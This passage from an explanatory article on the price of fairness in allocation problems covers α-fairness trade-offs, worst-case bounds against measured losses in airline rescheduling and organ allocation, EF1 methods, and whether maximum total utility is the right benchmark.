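| 2 | 30% | 32% | 7.6% | 3.9% |
| ∞ (max-min) | 36% | 0% | 8.5% | 0% |

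Bertsimas and colleagues suggest several ways to use such a curve. A planner can limit one loss and minimize the other. Limiting the loss of total utility to 20% leads to an α of about 0.6, while limiting the worst-off agent's loss to 20% leads to an α slightly above 3. A planner can also balance the two losses, which leads to an α of about 2. Balancing the losses measured that day, rather than the worst-case losses, would have led to an α of about 1 and raised total utility by only one percentage point.

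They also advise against values of α above 2 or below 0.5, because the planner could instead simply choose max-min or the highest total. The measured losses give little support to the advice against values below 0.5. On the May day, an α of 0.5 reduced the total by 5% and gave the worst-off airline 83% of its max-min savings. An α of 0 would have avoided the 5% loss but left that airline with no savings.

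### Common misreadings

A worst-case bound is not a forecast of the actual loss. A planner willing to lose up to 20% of the total might reject the max-min rule because its bound for four agents is 36%, yet the rule lost at most 8.5% when measured per flight. Real losses are not always small, since the same rule lost 27% and 31% when measured per passenger. Cao and colleagues suggest using their bounds as a cap and a benchmark for measured losses. If a measured loss is above the bound, either the calculation is wrong or the problem does not meet the bound's assumptions. A small average loss does not guarantee a small loss every time, because the kidney rounds lost 2.8% on average but 19% in the worst round.

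The airlines' 8.5% loss is a share of the delay that rescheduling could save, not of all delay. On that day, current practice produced 46,821 minutes of delay. The best schedule would have reduced this to 42,591 minutes, and the max-min schedule to 42,951, only 0.8% more than the best schedule.

A rule can have a low price because it changes little for the people it is supposed to help, so a low price does not prove that an allocation is good. The Nash rule for hearts loses only 2.8%, but it raises the worst-off class by four days per patient, compared with 18 under max-min. It also gives patients over 50 a smaller share of the hearts than the highest-total policy does.

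A low price of fairness describes only the best allocation that satisfies the fairness rule. On the random problems of Mascioli and colleagues, letting agents take turns picking goods kept 92% of the highest possible total utility on average. Envy-cycle elimination, which gives each good to an agent whom nobody envies without considering who values it most, kept 79% on average and 51% in the worst case. Both methods always produce EF1 allocations, so we can infer little about an allocation's total utility from knowing that it is EF1.

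Max-min fairness reduced the airlines' total savings by 360 minutes, or 8.5%, on the May day. Airline 4 lost 1,282.5 minutes, or 57% of its savings, airlines 2 and 3 lost 22.5 minutes each, and airline 1 gained 967.5 minutes. A planner who reports only the total loss omits what airline 4 will care about most. Reporting each agent's utility under both allocations avoids this.

### Is the highest total the right benchmark?

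All these losses are measured against the highest total utility, but critics deny that this should be the standard. In *The Price of Fairness*, Bertsimas and colleagues acknowledge the objection that maximising the sum may not be ethically sound, because it can greatly reduce some people's utility to benefit the whole system. Words such as "price" and "loss" also suggest that the highest total is the natural starting point and that fairness is a departure from it. Someone who believes airline 1 was entitled to a share of the savings would not describe giving it one as a loss.

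The usual reply is that the price only measures how much total utility a planner gives up. It does not imply that the planner should maximise total utility, and it is just as accurate for someone who gives the total little weight. A transplant programme that wants to put hard-to-match patients first still needs to know how many other patients will miss out.

This reply is convincing as long as the planner also looks at the price of efficiency, which measures how much fairness is lost by maximising the total. On the May day, maximising the total would have eliminated all of the worst-off airline's max-min savings, while max-min fairness would have reduced the total by 8.5%. The price of efficiency is not neutral either, because it depends on how fairness is measured. Bertsimas and colleagues chose the lowest utility partly because they required a measure on which the max-min allocation always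 scores best. By other common measures of inequality, such as the gap between the highest and lowest utility, a different allocation can be the fairest.
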